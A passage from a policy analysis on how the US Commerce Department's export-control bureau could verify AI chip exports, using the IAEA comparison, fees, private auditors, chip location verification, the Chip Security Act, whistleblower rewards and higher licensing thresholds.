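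IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That equals 38 people on site every day of the year, or four to five days for each activity. The bureau carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, more than half the IAEA's annual number of activities, but each officer averaged two or three checks a week.

The IAEA carries out just over two verification activities per location each year. At that rate, the hypothetical agency with 400 data centers would need about 920 visits instead of 40. It might need fewer, because nuclear inspectors have a stricter goal. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month (IAEA, 2025). The bureau has set no comparable goal for chips, so there is no agreed way to determine how many visits would be enough.

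The IAEA is also more open than the bureau about what it does not know. For some countries it concludes only that the material they declared is still in peaceful use. For others it draws a "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material and activities. By 2026 it had reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to a European Union statement (EEAS (2026)). At the end of 2024, three parties to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty had no safeguards agreement in force, and the agency drew no conclusion about them, according to a copy of its text at Energy Jobline (2025). Readers of the bureau's quota dashboard could not have told whether anyone had checked that the chips were still there.

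The comparison with nuclear inspections fails in several ways. States accept those inspections by agreement, while American officials need permission for each visit to a foreign data center. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, measure its radiation and seal its containers. A chip gives off no radiation to measure, and someone in another country can use it remotely.

Chips are easier to control than enriched uranium in some ways. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an agency could start with reliable records of how many exist. Old chips also lose value as better ones appear, while enriched uranium remains dangerous. But developers can train a model in a few months, so a yearly inspection might find missing chips only after the harm was done.

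A larger staff would not solve the problem of access, which even nuclear inspectors face. The IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there (IAEA, 2026). When its director general addressed the board that June, inspectors had resumed work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

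## What could make a worldwide regime manageable?

The two most useful changes would be to license only large clusters and to have chips report their location. Fewer orders would then need a license, and the location reports would help officials choose which data centers to visit. More staff, AI tools, outside audits, rewards for informants and help from partner governments could reduce the remaining work, but officials would still have to check the results.

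### More staff, better systems and steadier funding

More licensing officers would shorten the queue. By the earlier estimates, deciding 5,000 chip applications a year would take 29 to 86 more people and cost about $9 million to $27 million a year. Modernizing the bureau's computer systems would cost about another $100 million. These sums are small compared with the chip trade, since a single order for 10,000 H100s costs about $250 million at $25,000 a chip.

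Hiring technical experts for enforcement would also give the licensing staff more time for applications. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, Gregory Dunlap, a former head of the bureau's Los Angeles field office, says that agents typically have to ask the licensing staff in Washington whether a product needs a license. Experts on the enforcement side could answer faster. Dunlap expected thousands of people to apply for agents' jobs, but said that training new agents could take months or longer.

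It is hard to plan for staff who take a long time to train when an agency learns its budget once a year, often late. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses exports of weapons and military equipment, has a steadier income because the companies it regulates pay registration fees. Since January 2025, a company has paid $3,000 a year if it is new or had no licenses approved, $4,000 if it had one to five approved, and $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval beyond five if it had more, so a company with 50 approvals pays $53,500. The fees bring in tens of millions of dollars a year for an office that handles tens of thousands of applications.

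The Export Control Reform Act prohibits the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for license applications, so Congress would have to change the law before the bureau could collect fees. A charge of $1,100 on each of the 30,500 applications the bureau processed in 2025 would have raised about $34 million, or 14% of its 2026 budget. Paying for 86 more reviewers with fees from 5,000 chip applications would require charging about $5,300 each. That fee would add less than 3% to the cost of eight H100s and almost nothing to the cost of a large cluster.

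Fees can give an agency a reason to approve sales. The State Department's surcharge does this because it depends on the number of approvals. The bureau could avoid the problem by charging the same fee whatever it decided. Fee income would also fall when companies applied for fewer licenses, but the bureau would then have less work to do.

Fees and new staff would reduce only those delays caused by a shortage of reviewers. They would not help if leaders told officers to stop issuing licenses, as happened in early 2025.

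### Handing checks to companies

Officials can avoid reviewing every shipment if they approve a data center owner once and supervise it afterwards, as the diffusion rule would have done with validated end users. They can also make sellers and cloud companies find out who their customers are.

Nvidia has started doing some of this itself. Faisal reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), citing The Information, that neoclouds, which buy AI chips to rent them out, must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each needs before it allocates them chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also announced a team focused on national security and a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. It said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

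A manufacturer has some advantages over the bureau. It knows which chips it sold to whom, and it can withhold the next shipment without asking a foreign government. Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so Nvidia loses little by turning away a suspicious buyer. If supply caught up, it could lose a sale by doing so, and its checks might become less strict.

Company checks are useful for gathering information, but officials should not treat them as proof that chips stayed where they were sent. Nvidia's inspection did not stop the $120 million order that Epoch AI counts as smuggled, and Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every China application that the House committee described.

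#### Who audits the auditors?

Private auditors could count the chips at each approved data center, which would reduce the workload of the bureau's small staff abroad. But if each data center chooses and pays its own auditor, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

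The bureau could assign auditors to data centers in the same way, collect the fees itself and repeat a sample of the counts. If auditors visited 400 data centers a year and officials repeated 40 of those visits at random, a firm that audited 20 of the data centers would have an 88% chance of being checked at least once. Officials might catch a careless auditor even where no chips were missing, because the two counts would differ.

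The bureau's present staff could easily make forty repeat visits. The comparison with Gujarat is limited, though, because inspectors there could return to a factory without a foreign government's permission, and factories are harder to move than servers.

### Chips that report their location

Timing a message to a chip shows the maximum distance the chip can be from the sender. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends this method over satellite positioning, which someone can fake with about $200 of equipment and which may not work inside a data center.

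The check needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known location, and works as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a message that the chip could not have predicted.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, which identifies that particular chip.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Officials multiply that time by the speed of light and halve the result, because the signal had to travel both ways.

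Suppose a company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and one of them responds to a landmark server there in 3 milliseconds. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the round trip was at most 900 kilometers and the chip is within 450 kilometers of the server. The nearest part of China is more than 1,500 kilometers away, so the chip is not in China. Signals in optical fiber travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 300 kilometers, but the 450-kilometer limit holds even if the company uses a faster connection.

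A reply after 20 milliseconds would prove very little, because the machine could be up to 3,000 kilometers away, a range that includes southern China. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a machine's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows.

#### How well it works

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes tests of a location method on two Nvidia chips. The method located a recent B200 to within 44 kilometers. Using 167 landmarks, it placed an older V100 within 270 kilometers of its stated site and rejected all eleven decoys. The difference in accuracy came largely from the number of landmarks nearby.

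Other estimates depend on similar conditions. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometers). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

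That is good enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China. Enforcing country quotas would require more precision in some places. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart, so timing alone could not show which country's quota a chip should count against. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so officials would need nearby landmarks to show that a chip there is not in China.

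The equipment for verifying chips' locations is cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, repeats that figure and IAPS's assumption of "several dozen" landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that updating the chips would not be much work. The cost estimate does not include the officials who would follow up on the results.

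Under the procedure in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the bureau would periodically ask exporters or buyers to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. Officials in Washington could in principle get a signed reply from each of the Portuguese company's 10,000 H100s. Because each chip has its own key, the company could not show the same chips at two sites on the same day. *Hardware-Level Governance* also recommends a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction, much as inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material. The bureau would need something like this registry to know which chips should reply.

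#### Ways to cheat

A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could use a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer location checks meant for a chip in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by tiny physical differences, which are harder to copy than a key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tests a version of this that uses the slightly different delays inside each chip, and finds that a stand-in could not reproduce those delays.

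The smuggler can also disconnect the chip. Officials would then know that it had stopped responding but not where it was. That is still useful, because they might learn within weeks that 2,000 servers had stopped responding, which might take years to discover with present methods.

Location reports, like visits, do not show who is using a chip, so the bureau would still need customer records to enforce its rule on remote access.

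#### Nvidia's tool

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. It was optional at first, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, summarizing a Reuters report, said it would give a chip's rough location based on the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now says it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for the bureau's audits. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

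The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the number the bureau approved for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has set no start date for the new requirement, and the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the system excludes the H100s and H200s involved in many smuggling cases, although engineers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing method on the H100.

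#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported AI chips, by location or through inventories, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that this was the last approval the bills needed to be included. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the text, and the act was not yet law.

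The details matter because the earlier versions differ:

| Version | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | Location verification within 180 days of becoming law |
| House committee text, March 2026 | A "chip security mechanism" within one year, which could be on-site audits |
| Proposed House amendment, June 2026 | An assessment of possible mechanisms, beginning when the act becomes law |

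The first row follows PolicyRisk's summary of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the last follows the text posted by the House Rules Committee (2026). Under the committee text, the Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require, as Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Supporters such as the CAIS Action Fund present audits as a way to cover data centers that are not connected to the internet. But if the department relied mainly on audits, the act could worsen the shortage of inspectors. Rehman also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a company could move incriminating items before an audit.

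Chipmakers have argued publicly that the technology is not ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that chip tracking is feasible, since the company now plans to do a version of it across many countries.

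Nvidia has also warned against back doors and kill switches in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill expressly does not require anything that could hinder a chip's operation. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring advanced chips to have a valid license before they could connect.

#### False alarms

Dunlap's objection matters most for the bureau's workload. He expected many false positives, each of which the bureau would have to investigate. He thought spending money on more end-use checks and better paperwork would be more efficient.

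If officials checked 100,000 chips once a month and 1% failed to reply because of repairs or network faults, they would get 12,000 alarms a year. That is more than six times the number of end-use checks the bureau made in fiscal 2025. The Senate bill would also require exporters to tell the bureau promptly about credible signs of diversion, tampering or a wrong location.

When chips fail to report their location, officials could automatically request a second reply, then look for sites where many chips had stopped replying at the same time, instead of investigating each chip separately. Eight missing chips probably mean one broken server, but 8,000 would justify a telephone call and perhaps a visit. With sensible thresholds, location reports should save far more work than they create, but someone has to set those thresholds and write the software before the reports arrive. The bureau's specialists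 were still sorting shipping records in spreadsheets when the inspector general interviewed them.

### Paying people to report smuggling

A warehouse worker may know that servers left the night after an inspection, something an inspector is unlikely to discover alone. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill, would give people who report chip control violations a share of the resulting fines. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor lists it as S. 1473, with sponsors from both parties. In early December 2026, congressional leaders were attaching three other chip bills to the defense bill, but not this one.

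Rewards for informants could be large enough to compete with a smuggler's bribes. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At those rates, someone who reported the exports behind the $252.5 million Applied Materials fine would have received $25 million to $76 million. The government pays only after it collects a fine, so the main budget cost is the staff who read the reports.

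An employee who reports a front company might take a serious risk and receive nothing if the company closes before paying its fine. Congress could prevent this by having rewards paid from a common fund, so that fines on large manufacturers would pay for tips about companies that had disappeared.

More tips would also mean more work for agents who are already overloaded. Dunlap said many of them might be managing 30 cases at once. Still, a tip with serial numbers and an address could replace months of searching through shipping records, and an analyst could discard vague tips. I expect rewards would work best against large schemes, which need many people to keep quiet.

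### Sharing checks with partner governments

Partner governments could inspect data centers in their own countries and send the bureau the results. At least four of the bureau's twelve overseas staff in 2025 were in the diffusion rule's partner countries. If local officials took over their visits, the bureau could make up to about 540 more checks a year elsewhere, at the 2025 average of 135 per person. If all eighteen partners also lent two inspectors each for visits to other countries, those 36 people could make almost 4,900 checks a year at the same rate.

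Those are upper limits. Inspectors would need training, and a partner government might be reluctant to find fault with a company that employs many of its voters. The bureau could reduce that risk by repeating a few visits itself, as it could with private auditors. It would also have to share license details, although an inspector counting servers needs only the address, the serial numbers and the quantity.

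Customs records could also reduce the number of visits needed. Taiwan's records, for example, should show the AI servers that don't appear in US export filings because they ship directly to customers elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites work by Ramli that used existing trade data to look for hidden supply chains and intermediary countries. One of the customs codes in that work, 8542, covers all integrated circuits, and complete servers are usually declared under another code. Officials would have to match the records with manufacturers' serial numbers to tell a rack of H100s from a shipment of ordinary computers.

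### Licensing only the largest clusters

A higher threshold would reduce the number of decisions more than any other measure. The table shows how many orders there would be if all 120 quota countries used their full default quotas over three years and every order was exactly at the threshold. It assumes that each application takes three times the average effort.

| Smallest order that needs a license | Most orders a year | Reviewers needed |
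|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | About 2,000 | About 34 |
| 10,000 H100s | About 200 | 3 or 4 |

Even if each of the 200 large orders took ten times the average effort, the bureau would need only about 12 reviewers. It could study every order closely and visit every site. Small resellers, which submitted most of the applications in the earlier high scenario, would not have to file any.

Buyers could respond by splitting their orders. A smuggler who wants 10,000 H100s could have eleven companies buy about 909 each, and none of them would need a license even at the lower threshold. The $120 million order that Epoch AI describes was for 2,400 chips, so it would not have needed a license under a 10,000-chip threshold, even as a single order.

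Officials can make it harder to split purchases by combining the totals for companies with the same owner and for connected sites. The November 2026 rule already does something similar for remote access, with a limit of 12 million TPP across linked data centers. Location reports would also help, since eleven unrelated buyers whose chips all reported locations in one small area would look suspicious. Large clusters are also difficult to hide from the local electricity company, because 10,000 H100s in one place need about 13 megawatts for the servers alone.

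The right threshold depends on the purpose. A threshold of 10,000 H100s might be adequate if the bureau cares only about where companies build very large clusters. To keep chips out of China, it would need at least a record of much smaller sales, because smugglers can assemble a large cluster from many small purchases. Requiring sellers to register small orders, without making them wait for a license, would provide that record and take little staff time.

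### AI tools for screening applications

There is little public evidence that the bureau uses AI to screen license applications. In *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*, Hammond (2024) told a House subcommittee that the bureau's agents worked with "Google searches and giant spreadsheets", and proposed using machine learning to process license requests and spot anomalies in supply chains. The bureau told its inspector general that it was working on automated tools but was waiting for money.

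A screening tool could save officials considerable work. Suppose 50 of 5,000 applications are attempts at diversion, and the tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the legitimate ones. Officials would have about 293 applications to study instead of 5,000. At four days per application, the work would take about five people instead of 87. These error rates are hypothetical, since nobody has published real ones for chip licenses.

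In this example the tool would also miss five of the 50 bad applications. If one of them was for 10,000 chips, the mistake could outweigh all the time saved. Officials could limit the damage by reading every large application themselves and letting the tool sort the small ones. They should also read a random sample of the applications it clears, since smugglers would learn what kind of paperwork gets through.

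AI could be more useful for work that officials now do badly or not at all, such as matching "Inc." with "Incorporated", finding companies that share an owner, or comparing a data center's inventory with sellers' reports. An error in this work usually wastes an hour of someone's time and does not release any chips. But the tools would need access to records that the bureau and the Defense Department keep in separate systems, some of them classified, so the government would have to solve the old computer problems first.

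### Ranking the measures

The measures address three bottlenecks, and their order of priority depends on which bottleneck is holding up the work. Each row of the table lists the most useful measure first.

| Bottleneck | Measures, most useful first | Main reason for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Higher thresholds; advance approval of data centers; more licensing staff; AI screening | Removing an application saves more time than processing it faster, and AI screening has no published results |
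| Data | Location reports with a chip registry; customs records; customer checks by companies; whistleblower rewards | Location reports cover every participating chip, while tips arrive unpredictably |
| Physical verification | More officers abroad; partner inspectors; private auditors | The bureau controls its own officers, but has to check the work of the others |

Higher thresholds and location reports rank first overall because they reduce the work without requiring hundreds of new officials. Raising the thresholds needs only a change in the regulations. Location reports also ease the third bottleneck, since officers could skip most sites where the chips responded normally and visit those where they did not. Those visits would still need the company's cooperation and the host government's permission, and no measure in the table would give officials a right to enter.
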